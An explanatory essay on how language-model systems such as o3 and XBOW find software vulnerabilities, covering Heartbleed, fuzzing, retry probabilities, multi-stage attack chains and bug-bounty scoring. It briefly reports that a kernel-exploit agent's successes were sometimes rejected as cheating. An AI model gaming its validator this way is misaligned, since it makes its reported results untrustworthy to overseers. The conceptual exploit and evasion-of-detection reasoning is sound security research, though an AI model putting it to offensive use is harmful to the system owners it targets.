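# How AI Came to Find Software Vulnerabilities: Wide, Repeated Search, Expert Insight and the Forecasts

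## Finding, proving and using a software flaw, and the standing of elite hackers

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's password or taking over a machine. Some people look for vulnerabilities to fix them, others to break in. For decades the best hunters were a small group of specialists, admired for their ingenuity. In 2024 and 2025, AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text and code) began to find zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, in widely used programs, and one system reached the top of a public ranking of bug hunters.

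One explanation is that these AI systems succeeded by covering more code and trying more often than people do, rather than through the flashes of insight for which elite hackers are famous. On this view, attacks that join many steps stayed harder, and admiration for elite hackers led forecasters to expect something else. Following a single flaw from discovery to use introduces most of the terms needed to test this explanation.

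### One flaw, from discovery to attack

When a user captions a photo on a small, hypothetical photo-sharing site, the user's browser sends the server the caption's length, followed by the caption. The server sends a copy back as confirmation, using the stated length to decide how much memory to copy. But the programmer forgot to make the server check the stated length against the actual caption. A visitor can therefore send the five letters "Paris", state a length of 60,000, and receive "Paris" followed by the next 59,995 characters in the server's memory. Those characters are often junk, but sometimes they include the password that the administrator typed a moment ago.

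The site is invented, but the same mistake caused Heartbleed, a real flaw made public in April 2014. It was in OpenSSL, the toolkit that encrypts traffic for much of the web. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the same sequence: the code never verifies the stated length, so the copying instruction runs past the end of the data and private information leaks.

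*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models can do in this field, begins the process with the choice of a target. That choice matters because nobody finds the caption flaw without opening the caption code. A suspicious line may not be a vulnerability, because another part of the server might reject oversized numbers before they reach it. The finder therefore needs a proof, meaning an input that triggers the flaw. Here, one message with a false length is enough. A validator checks the proof automatically, for instance by planting a secret in the server's memory and testing whether the server sends it back. Precision is the share of reported vulnerabilities that prove to be real. It leaves out the flaws that a finder missed, which nobody can count in real software.

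An exploit goes beyond proving that a vulnerability exists. It is a working program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something. The caption flaw is easy to exploit once proven, because an attacker can send the message a thousand times and search the replies for passwords. For a flaw that only crashes a browser, getting from the crash to control of the machine can be most of the work.

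An honest finder now reports the flaw. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that mediates between finders and software makers, describes the steps that follow. The maker checks the report, ranks it against others, and prepares and tests a fix. Finder and maker then publish, and whoever runs the software installs the fix. Many organisations reward or credit outsiders for such reports through a programme called a bug bounty. Finders commonly give the maker 90 days before they release the details. Lbath and colleagues point out that this custom is based on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. They cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year.

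The repair to the caption server is a single comparison. Heartbleed's took a few lines, according to *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014), a study of why nobody had caught it sooner. Publication usually brings a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations assign the numbers. Many are the software's own makers, and others are researchers or bounty companies. The rules affect any later count, because two conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination make one entry, and behaviour with no effect on security should get none. The numbering doesn't reflect difficulty, so the caption flaw and one that took great ingenuity would each get one number.

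Many machines remain vulnerable after a fix is published. Lbath and colleagues report that in large companies a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Attackers who know of a flaw before the software's maker does can exploit it for longer. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. According to Wheeler, Heartbleed, a flaw caused by a missing length check, led to hijacked accounts at the parenting site Mumsnet and a breach at an American hospital company that exposed data on an estimated 4.5 million patients.

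A breach like that is usually a multi-stage attack, which needs several steps to succeed in order. An attacker on the photo site, for example, would read the administrator's password out of memory, log in, gain wider rights on the server, move to the machine that holds customer records, and copy them. An exploit chain is a multi-stage attack on a single device. Apple describes the spyware that governments buy as a chain of many vulnerabilities, each of which gets the attacker past another of the phone's internal barriers.

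### How people and tools found flaws before language models

Two groups found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, using different methods. Neel Mehta and colleagues at Google found it on 21 March 2014 by reading the source code during a code review. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it on 2 April with a new extension to their fuzzer. Wheeler's account of those who missed it is more instructive than either discovery.

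Static analysis tools automate code reading by scanning code without running it and looking for patterns that tend to go wrong. Several leading commercial tools would have missed Heartbleed in normal use because OpenSSL's code was too tangled for their rules of thumb. One company's tool flagged the flaw after its engineers ran a slower analysis on the right section, but Wheeler doesn't count this because anyone who already knows where the problem is doesn't need a tool. A free program called CQual++ could apparently have found the flaw unaided, though the user who reported this said the program was somewhat difficult to run and interpret.

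Fuzzing feeds a program vast numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin developed it in 1988. In principle it suits length errors well, because a fuzzer tries lengths that no programmer thought of. But a program that reads too far in memory usually keeps running instead of crashing, so an ordinary fuzzer could trigger Heartbleed without detecting it.

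The remedy is a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a program's memory and halts the program at the first illegal access. AddressSanitizer, first released in 2012, slows programs by about 73% on average, which is tolerable in testing. In 2015 Hanno Boeck paired it with the fuzzer american fuzzy lop, and the combination found Heartbleed in six hours on ordinary hardware. Boeck already knew about the flaw, and he acknowledged that the fuzzer had improved a lot since Heartbleed was discovered. Still, automatic attempts found a flaw that many other tools had missed, once there was a reliable way to recognise success.

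Google's OSS-Fuzz service now continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, but GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives reasons to doubt that the easy flaws are gone. GStreamer, which handles media files on many Linux desktops, had been in the service for seven years when a member of GitHub's security team found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL, by then a heavily studied project, had 139 fuzzers. Nobody was fuzzing the library that Ubuntu's standard document viewer relied on for DjVu, a half-forgotten format for scanned pages.

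Neglect is only part of the reason fuzzers miss flaws. Some flaws appear only at one exact value that random changes are unlikely to hit. Others need an input of more than two gigabytes or many seconds of running time, well past fuzzers' usual limits. More fuzzing does little to find these flaws, so the GitHub researcher recommends other methods, including reading the code manually.

Hunters also start from known flaws. In variant analysis, they look for the same mistake elsewhere or for a way around an incomplete fix. If the photo site's programmer forgot one length check, for example, they may have made the same mistake in the code that handles comments. Stone (2022), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, examined the 18 zero-days that defenders had caught attackers using in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of bugs that vendors had already patched. In one iPhone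 case, the earlier patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. The share for the whole year was somewhat lower, at more than 40% of 41 zero-days, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*. These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and the stealthiest attacks may differ.

### What earns a hacker standing

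Little of this work is glamorous, and hackers become famous for only a few kinds of achievement. They can win a contest such as Pwn2Own, where entrants break into fully updated browsers, phones and other products in front of judges. They can also win capture-the-flag contests, where players break into targets built for the purpose and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text (the flag). A technical write-up on Project Zero's blog also brings standing, as does a place in a public ranking. For example, Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* records that in January 2026 the team behind Google's Chrome browser announced its top 20 bug reporters of the previous year.

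Bug bounties follow the same ranking. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for an exploit chain comparable to government spyware, and set $1,000 for low-impact reports outside its main categories. Apple said it prefers working exploits to theoretical flaws, and chains to single exploits. Google's base reward for a memory flaw in Chrome is $500, and a full exploit chain earns up to $250,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. The best attack on a Pixel phone can earn $1.5 million.

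Prices are an imperfect measure of how much hackers admire an attack, because Apple pays most for the attacks that most threaten its customers. Google's $500 is also partly a result of AI. Google has cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of what they were, and in an announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, it explained that AI had made variants of known problems much easier to find. The price gap was therefore narrower in 2024, when forecasters were forming their views, than it is now.

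Prestige influences where elite hackers look for flaws, as Thomas and Erin Ptacek describe in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). Thomas Ptacek found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years. The essay recalls elite exploit developers who learned the internals of font-rendering code only because it helped them break browsers, which were "valuable and high-status targets". The best people did not bother with hospital systems, routers and printers, because a dependable attack on Chrome was worth far more than the ransom a criminal might win by breaking into one of those. The Ptaceks conclude that a shortage of elite attention had been protecting a great deal of software, alongside its actual defences.

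They also think that deep insight, the part of the craft people admire, is only a small part of it. It sometimes matters, they say, but so do determination, luck and knowing the literature, and the finds with the most impact "tended to be the boring ones". This is one veteran's recollection, but it fits Stone's figures. Stone said in 2022 that at least half of the zero-day exploits she examined were closely related to earlier bugs, although people often imagine such exploits as so advanced that defence is hopeless.

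### Three claims, and what would count against them

The explanation under test bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. AI systems found vulnerabilities mainly through breadth and persistence.
2. Multi-stage attacks stayed harder for these systems than finding flaws did, and came later.
3. The prestige of elite hackers misled forecasters about what AI would be able to do.

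Breadth means covering many files, programs or targets, including ones experts would not choose to examine. Persistence means trying the same target many times, or for a very long time, at a low cost per attempt. Insight is an idea needed to find a flaw that no number of ordinary attempts would uncover. If an AI system reports the caption flaw and nobody had ever read the caption code, breadth explains the find. If experts had read the code closely and the system found the flaw on its three-hundredth try, the explanation is persistence.

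Under this definition of insight, no single find settles the matter, because a defender of breadth and persistence can always reply that a few thousand more ordinary attempts would have turned up the same flaw. Comparisons are needed instead. The claim that breadth and persistence explain AI's finds would be weaker if those finds were concentrated in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years, and came after only a few attempts. It would also be weaker if a newer model found far more than an older one given the same targets and number of tries. That second result need not show insight, since the newer model may simply read code more competently, but it would mean that quantity was not the main cause. The strongest evidence would be a flaw that took a technique nobody had written down to find. The most gifted person Thomas Ptacek knows in the field expects AI to find zero-days in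 nearly everything, but as variations on documented themes, and doubts that it can recreate the many tricks that practitioners never published.

The experts disagree more openly about multi-stage attacks. A friend of Ptacek's at a large software company thinks that layered defences will keep exploits difficult even after flaws become easy to find. The Ptaceks see a stack of four barriers as the same problem four times, and they expect AI agents (models that act through software tools) to get through it soon. The claim that long attacks lag behind flaw-finding is wrong if AI systems began to complete them about as early and as reliably as they found single flaws. A fair comparison has to account for the number of tries, the defences in place and the scaffold, which is the code around a language model that gives it tools, splits up the work and filters its results. It also has to include dates,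 because a lag that existed in 2025 could have disappeared by the end of 2026.

The claim that hackers' prestige misled forecasters needs the most evidence, because it is about why they forecast as they did. For it to be true, forecasters must have underestimated AI, and they must have done so because they saw hacking as rare genius. Accurate forecasts would refute the claim. So would equally large errors about fields without that prestige, or written reasoning based on other things, such as poor test scores or floods of false reports. The claim would also be weaker if the people closest to elite hacking had forecast better than outsiders.

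Reputation matters in this field. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), a reply to the Ptaceks' essay, says that when Thomas Ptacek speaks about vulnerability research, "I certainly listen". Deference to an expert is harmless if the expert is right. Ptacek spent a week putting the forecast in the Ptaceks' essay to veteran researchers, and none disputed its direction. But that was in March 2026, when AI systems had already found hundreds of serious flaws, so their responses reveal little about what they expected in 2023.

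## Theory: why many cheap attempts can find what experts miss

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of noticing the caption flaw each time it reads the photo site's code. That would be a poor success rate for an expert, but running the system again costs little, so the chance that at least one run succeeds matters more. Let p be the chance that a single run succeeds, and assume the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that all n runs fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 runs and 95% after 300.

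Finding a flaw takes 1/p runs on average, so if one run costs c, each find costs c/p on average. At an invented price of $4 a run, finding the caption flaw costs $400. A consultant who charges $10,000 for a review and spots the flaw half the time costs $20,000 per find. That is 50 times as much, although the consultant is 50 times as likely to spot the flaw in one attempt.

The formula also applies to searching many files. If each of a thousand files has a 1% chance of yielding a find, the search yields ten on average, and nobody has to guess in advance which ten files to read. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a 2020 study, found evidence that human teams also hunt for vulnerabilities more effectively when they work breadth-first, surveying many targets before studying any in depth.

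### Heelan's hundred runs

In May 2025, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan published figures that can be used in this calculation in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had already found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it, which sometimes lets an attacker take control. Spotting it requires working out how to trigger the release, which paths through the code fail to replace the released data, and where else the program might access that data. Heelan thought the flaw would take ten minutes to explain to a colleague.

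Heelan gave o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, about 3,300 lines of the relevant code and asked it to look for use-after-free flaws. He ran the same request 100 times without any tools or scaffold. o3 reported the flaw in 8 runs, found nothing wrong in 66, and gave 28 false alarms (the published counts add up to 102). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

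| Chance per run | Average runs per find | Runs for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (o3, 3,300 lines) | 12.5 | 36 |
| 3% (Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines) | 33 | 99 |
| 1% (o3, 12,000 lines) | 100 | 299 |

These rates are rough. The gap between 3 and 8 finds could be luck, and a model with a 2% chance of success per run would still find nothing in 100 runs about 13% of the time.

The bottom row of the table comes from a harder version of the test. Heelan gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines, and it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But its other reports included a flaw Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. It arises when two connections share one session and one logs off while the other is still working. The smaller bundle didn't include the logoff code, so o3 could never have reported this flaw from it. Because the extra code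 also made the known flaw harder to find, a search with a fixed budget has to trade off covering more code against making more attempts on the same code.

Heelan's own expertise also accounts for part of these odds. A person chose the module, the kind of flaw and the slice of code.

### Where repetition stops paying

Real runs are not independent. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the patches for 100 known Linux kernel flaws and asked it to trigger each flaw on an unpatched machine. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, triggered 56 in one run and 52 in another. If every flaw had been equally hard and the runs independent, the two together would have triggered about 79, but they triggered 63. Pu and colleagues then reran the failures until a round added nothing, which brought the total to 64.

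The agent's runs overlapped because it could trigger some flaws nearly every time and others almost never, a difference that the 56% average does not show. But the last rounds amounted to only about 70 attempts, with one success. That result is equally consistent with flaws the agent could never trigger and with flaws it had a 1% chance of triggering per run, which are the kind a search of 300 runs is meant to find.

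Repeated scans help most with flaws that a model finds on some runs but not others. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical runs on the same web plugins, and for several models finding the known flaw was like a coin flip. At those odds, three independent runs would find the flaw at least once 88% of the time. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from Snyk, which sells a code scanner, shows less benefit from repetition. Models found 158 distinct flaws on its reference list, and 85% of these appeared in all five repeated scans, so rerunning added few. Of the reports that matched nothing on the list, only 14% appeared in all five scans, and half appeared just once. Some of these unmatched reports may describe real flaws, since the list came from Snyk's own scanner, but someone has to check them.

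Even fully automatic searches slow down. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied such searches on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of computing time. They found that exponentially more machines cover the same code exponentially faster but reach new code only linearly faster. Each doubling of the machines therefore adds roughly the same amount of new code, but requires twice as many extra machines as the previous doubling.

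The formula c/p leaves out the cost of checking false alarms. If each run produces f false alarms on average and each costs h to check, the cost per find is (c + f × h)/p. In Heelan's smaller test, o3 produced 3.5 false alarms for every real find. In the larger test, Heelan estimated about 50. At an hour per check, an expert would then spend more than a working week on false alarms for each real flaw, however little the runs cost.

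A validator can take over that work only if it is reliable. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs repeatedly until one passed a basic set of tests, then applied stricter tests, which showed that some of the passing programs were wrong. Extra attempts cannot fix this, because the search stops at the first program that passes, right or wrong. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. Harder problems require more attempts, and more of the wrong answers to them pass the basic tests.

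Much of the search for software flaws avoids this ceiling because the findings can be checked. If the photo site's server returns a planted secret, the flaw is real. A crash is nearly as good as proof, although Pu and colleagues had to reject some of their agent's successes as cheating. Flaws in a program's rules about who may see what are harder to check, since nothing crashes when the wrong person reads a file.

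For some flaws, the chance p that a single run finds them is close to zero. If p is one in a million, a 95% chance of success takes about three million runs, which would cost $12 million at $4 each. In practice, finding such a flaw requires insight or a model with a higher p.

### Stored knowledge and scarce attention

Those odds depend on the model as well as the flaw. The Ptaceks' *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* also offers an explanation of why models' odds improved. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, already encode the documented bug classes (recurring kinds of mistake, such as use-after-free) and the ways that large systems fit together. The Ptaceks argue that most vulnerability research consists of matching code against those classes and then working out whether an attacker's input can reach the weak spot. An agent can also continue this work indefinitely without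 getting bored. The programmer Simon Willison's note on *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* summarizes the argument as a combination of built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force.

Brute force counts as breadth or persistence, but stored knowledge is a third factor that raises the chance that any one attempt succeeds. It isn't insight either, because someone else had the idea first and wrote it down.

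One of the Ptaceks' examples shows how insight becomes knowledge. About a dozen years ago, someone noticed that Rails, a popular framework for building websites, accepted input in a format called YAML. The code that read YAML would create any object the input specified, and the right objects could make the site run an attacker's program. Putting those details together took ingenuity, and the discovery disrupted the Rails community for weeks. The details are now in models' training data. The Ptaceks think a user need only ask a model whether an anonymous visitor could run code on a given site.

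Without that knowledge, repetition helps little. A jericho.blog post describes an attempt, a couple of years before the Ptaceks wrote, to have ChatGPT find one of the simplest kinds of web flaw in a code repository. Every flaw it reported was made up, and some were in files that didn't exist. A thousand more runs at that level would mostly have produced more made-up flaws. This is one person's informal trial, but it counts against any explanation based on the number of attempts alone.

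The essay's main example combines all three ingredients. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, uses a short script that goes through a program's source files and, for each one, prompts the model to find an exploitable vulnerability in the whole project, starting from that file. A second pass has the model verify that each reported flaw is exploitable. The Ptaceks put the success rate at almost 100%. Changing the starting file spreads the search over the code and makes the runs less likely to repeat one another. Carlini used no code indexers, fuzzers or other specialist tools, which the Ptaceks had imagined AI would need.

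Two of the people Thomas Ptacek consulted doubted parts of this. One objection is that some tricks are unpublished, so p may stay near zero where only a few people know the necessary trick. The Ptaceks accept that this leaves room for the very best humans. The friend at a large software company expects the best results to go to people who can bring program-analysis tools and formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a program can do). If that is right, p will depend heavily on the scaffold and the person who built it.

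### How many flaws are left to find

Attention can only have been the bottleneck if there were many flaws left to find. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) takes up a question that the security writer Bruce Schneier had asked the year before, whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability is real progress if a program has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has six thousand.

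Early studies did not settle whether finding flaws depletes the supply. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2004) could not rule out that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate, as they would if the supply were practically endless. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs of depletion in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit it heavily, but a later analysis of more data found that the decline started later and was slower. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) concluded that finding and patching flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers makes it harder for attackers to find more.

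Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile these results. Enough work can make flaws rare in a program such as OpenSSL or Chrome, but there is an enormous amount of other code, and people keep writing more. This fits the neglected media libraries that GitHub's researcher examined, and broad search should find the most in such code. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* makes the bolder claim that each better tool exposes flaws no earlier tool could reach, even in well-studied code. AISLE sells AI flaw-finding and gains if this is true, though the slow yield of fuzzing on OpenSSL is a fair example of it.

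Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but the overlap between what different searchers find gives a clue to how many there are. Geer borrows a method from biologists who count the frogs in a pond. They catch and mark 41 frogs, release them, and later catch 62, of which six carry marks. If the same share of all the frogs in the pond is marked, there are about 424 frogs, or 377 with a standard correction. If two teams search the same program and report few flaws in common, they have probably left many unfound.

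Measured overlap between human finders is low:

- The yearly estimate of 5.7% for privately held zero-days comes from RAND, an American think tank that examined more than 200 exploits from one stockpile. The average zero-day lasted 6.9 years, according to FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017).
- Ozment's count of Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 gave a little under 8%.
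- Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found 12.7% across more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Their first version put Chrome and Firefox about three points higher, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own fuzzing system had generated.

The rates differ partly because the samples differ. RAND studied flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to software makers, whose products many hunters search at once.

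Low overlap doesn't prove that flaws are plentiful, since the finders may have been looking in different places. Overlap can also mislead when some flaws are easier to find than others. In Geer's pond, frogs that are easy to catch turn up twice and make the population look smaller than it is. If others found 5.7% of the remaining flaws in the stockpile each year, they would have found 56% of the stockpile after 14 years, but CyberScoop reports that RAND measured 40%. Others probably found the easier flaws early and then had only harder ones left to find, much as reruns of the kernel agent added almost nothing.

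These rates may also be a poor guide to AI, because customers of the same AI company may be using the same model, without the differences in habits and knowledge that separate human researchers. If 85% of a model's findings recur in every scan, as in Snyk's test, people who separately run one model on the same code should find the same flaws far more often than RAND's 5.7%. That would undermine the 90-day disclosure custom. It would also mean that a widely used model runs out of flaws it can find fairly quickly, until a better model arrives. Lbath and colleagues still treat depletion as an open question in November 2026.

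### Why chains should lag

When every step of an attack has to succeed, each added step makes the whole attack less likely to work. If an attack takes k steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability pᵏ. A 20-step attack has about a 12% chance of success if each step has a 90% chance, and about a one-in-a-million chance if each step has a 50% chance.

o3 was useful to Heelan at 8% per run because a failed run cost almost nothing. To complete a twenty-step attack even half the time, an agent must get each step right 96.6% of the time. A model that improves steadily will pass 8% long before it reaches 96.6%, and this is why the theory predicts that multi-stage attacks lag behind flaw-finding.

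The prediction depends on the agent getting one try at each step. If it can check every step and retry a failed one once, each step's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and all twenty succeed about 82% of the time. That takes only about two extra tries over the whole attack. Restarting the whole attack after each failure is much less efficient, because it takes 24 attempts to have a 95% chance of one complete success.

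Researchers disagree about how well agents recover from their mistakes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used a set of 170 software and reasoning tasks from the research organisation METR. Agents' success rates fell with task length roughly as if they ran a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, but only 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks. Ord took the pattern as a hint that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

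Ord no longer thinks the risk is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his newer view that it falls as a task goes on, but argues that the data cannot show this either. Agents fail at hard tasks early, so the tasks that last longer are mostly easy ones, and the risk across a mixture of tasks can appear to fall even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster than it would if steps were independent, because agents tend to persist in an early error. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 76% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula gives 33%. But the average over all ten models in the study fell only from 76% to about 50%, which is better than the formula gives. The formula is therefore a reasonable baseline, but agents can do better or worse than it predicts.

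Even an agent that recovers well needs a setting that allows second tries. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), Heelan argued that anyone can get results by spending more on computing when an agent can search the possibilities unaided and has a fast, accurate check on its answers. Writing an exploit meets both conditions. The agent can fail many times on its own copy of the target without being noticed, then use only the version that works. One of Heelan's agents chained seven function calls to get past several defences in about three hours. Moving through somebody else's network is different, because a wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation.

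The formula can include that risk. Suppose an agent can retry each step without limit, but each failure has a chance d of getting it caught and thrown out. If each try works with probability p, the agent eventually completes the step with probability p/(p + (1 − p)d). When p is 90%, a twenty-step attack succeeds about 80% of the time if defenders notice one failure in ten, and 34% if they notice half. Good monitoring protects a network by preventing retries, so if defenders notice every failure, the attacker's chance of success falls back to 12%.

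The disagreement over layered defences depends on the same quantities. The Ptaceks' view that four barriers are one problem repeated is plausible for a phone or browser, which an attacker can buy or download and then attack in private, one barrier at a time. Their friend replies, in effect, that hardened barriers lower p itself, so retries help less. jericho.blog points out that many attacks don't have to get through such barriers. The barriers don't protect a company whose public website lets visitors send commands to its main database.

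Several developments could therefore close the gap: more reliable steps, better checks on each step, realistic copies of networks to rehearse on, and failures that are harder to detect. Small gains in reliability matter, because raising each step's success rate from 90% to 99% helps as much as allowing a second try at each step. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can also attack many of them. An attack that works 12% of the time would break into about 12 of 100 companies.

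## An AI system at the top of a bug-bounty ranking

HackerOne runs bug bounties for large companies and ranks the hackers who take part. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how, in June 2025, an AI system reached first place in the US ranking for the first time. The system and the startup that built it are both called XBOW. The system tests live websites without seeing their source code, as bounty hunters usually must.

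XBOW had been on the platform for months by then. Early in 2025, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins quoted the company in *Welcome, Hackbots* as saying that it had reached 11th place in the US with 65 reports since September. The company's claim to the global ranking came later, on 18 August 2025, when Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had come first worldwide for the second quarter of the year.

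The US title is narrower than it sounds, since a country's ranking includes only hackers who select that country in their profile, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*. TechSpot put XBOW's score nearly 25% above that of the closest human in that group.

### How the ranking awards points

The score, called reputation, depends on how programmes respond to a hacker's reports, not on how much money the hacker earns or how difficult the flaws are to find. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker gets 7 points when a programme accepts a report, whether the flaw is a small leak or a way to take over the whole site. If the programme also pays a bounty, the hacker gets 10 to 50 more points, depending on how the payment compares with that programme's average. The hacker loses 5 points for a rejected report, but none for a report that the programme files as informative or that the hacker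 withdraws.

These rules favour hackers who submit many reports. Nine accepted reports of minor flaws, all unpaid, earn more than the best possible report, which earns 57 points. A generous bounty earns as many points from a programme that usually pays $100 as from one that usually pays $10,000. A hacker who submits many doubtful reports loses little if programmes file them as informative.

HackerOne gives 7 points for an accepted report, so XBOW's 433 accepted reports would have earned up to 3,031 points even if none had received a bounty. About 2,100 of those points were provisional, because HackerOne takes the 7 points back if the programme later closes the report without resolving it.

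### From a programme's rules to a submitted report

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than a startup would have the resources to test. XBOW's staff therefore built a pipeline to choose which targets the AI system should test.

Each programme publishes rules about which sites hackers may test and which flaws it will accept, often in ordinary prose. Language models turned these rules into a database, with some manual correction. At least one error got through, and a programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. Other software then expanded each listed web address into all the sites beneath it, which widened the search to far more sites than any person could work through.

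A scoring system ranked the most promising sites first, based on their appearance, firewalls, login forms and technologies, and on how many pages and functions a visitor could reach. XBOW's staff had written down the kind of judgement that experienced hunters make by feel and applied it to every site on the list, so expert knowledge guided the wide search from the start.

XBOW next removed near-identical sites. Companies often keep several copies of a website for testing, and a flaw in one copy is probably in the others too. XBOW compared the sites' text and screenshots, grouped similar ones and tested one from each group.

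XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop for *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that a person gives the system a web address, and sometimes login details, and the system does the rest. Each task has a time budget. If a task takes more than 100 attempts, engineers treat that as a sign that the system needs adjusting.

Validators checked whatever the agents reported. One deals with cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. On the photo-sharing site, for example, a visitor might hide a small program in a caption, and a server that didn't check captions would send it to everyone who viewed the photo. XBOW's validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the planted code runs. Some validators use a language model, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW argued for checks that don't. NYU's *An AI-driven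 pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes his warning "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

Whoever writes such a check must know exactly what counts as proof of each kind of flaw, and this is probably the most valuable expertise in the pipeline. Relying on these checks also limits what the system can report, because it is much easier to confirm that code ran in a browser than that a customer saw someone else's invoice.

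XBOW describes its findings as fully automated, but its security team reviewed each one before submission, as HackerOne's rules for AI systems required. Outsiders cannot tell how many findings the reviewers rejected. Removing dull or doubtful reports would improve XBOW's record even if the model were no better.

### Working through the 1,060 reports

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and published outcomes for 886 of them. Another 158 were new or awaiting review.

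| Outcome | Reports | Share of 886 | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved (accepted and fixed) | 130 | 15% | 7 |
| Triaged (accepted, not fixed) | 303 | 34% | 7 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 23% | 2 at most |
| Informative | 209 | 24% | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% | −5, or 0 if withdrawn |

Lbath and colleagues write that programmes judged 72% of XBOW's 886 reports to be genuine. That figure is correct only if the 208 duplicates count as genuine, which raises the total from 433 (130 plus 303) to 641. Counting them makes sense as a measure of precision, because a flaw is real even if someone else found it first. The share of reports that contributed new flaws is 433 of 886, or 49%. Excluding duplicates from the calculation gives 433 of 678, or 64%.

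These percentages are approximate. HackerOne's rules allow a report to be marked as a duplicate of an invalid one, so a few of the 208 duplicates may not be genuine. On the other hand, XBOW says that many of its informative reports described real behaviour that a programme had chosen to exclude, such as flaws in another company's software. De Moor put the system's false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the kind of flaw. XBOW's statement that programmes confirmed "every submission" as a real issue still doesn't match its own counts.

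The duplicates also give a rough measure of overlap with other hunters. Of the 641 reports that count as genuine, 208 (32%) described a flaw that someone had already reported. That is well above the 12.7% that Herr, Schneier and Morris found across several large products, but many bounty hunters search the same sites at the same time, and flaws that companies are slow to fix remain for others to find. Some of the 208 may even duplicate XBOW's own reports, because programmes can merge reports that share one cause. Without the duplicate rate for human hunters on the same programmes, the 32% is not evidence that XBOW was less original than they were.

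The other two thirds were new, on sites whose owners had invited hackers to attack them. XBOW's figures don't show whether people had looked closely at those pages and missed something or whether nobody had looked closely at all.

### Easy flaws on quiet programmes

In the 90 days before XBOW's announcement, programmes rated 54 of its submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third were therefore high or critical, more than the system's reputation for trivial finds would suggest. But the critical share fell as the volume grew, from 20 of 65 early reports (31%), by XBOW's count, to 54 of these 885 (6%).

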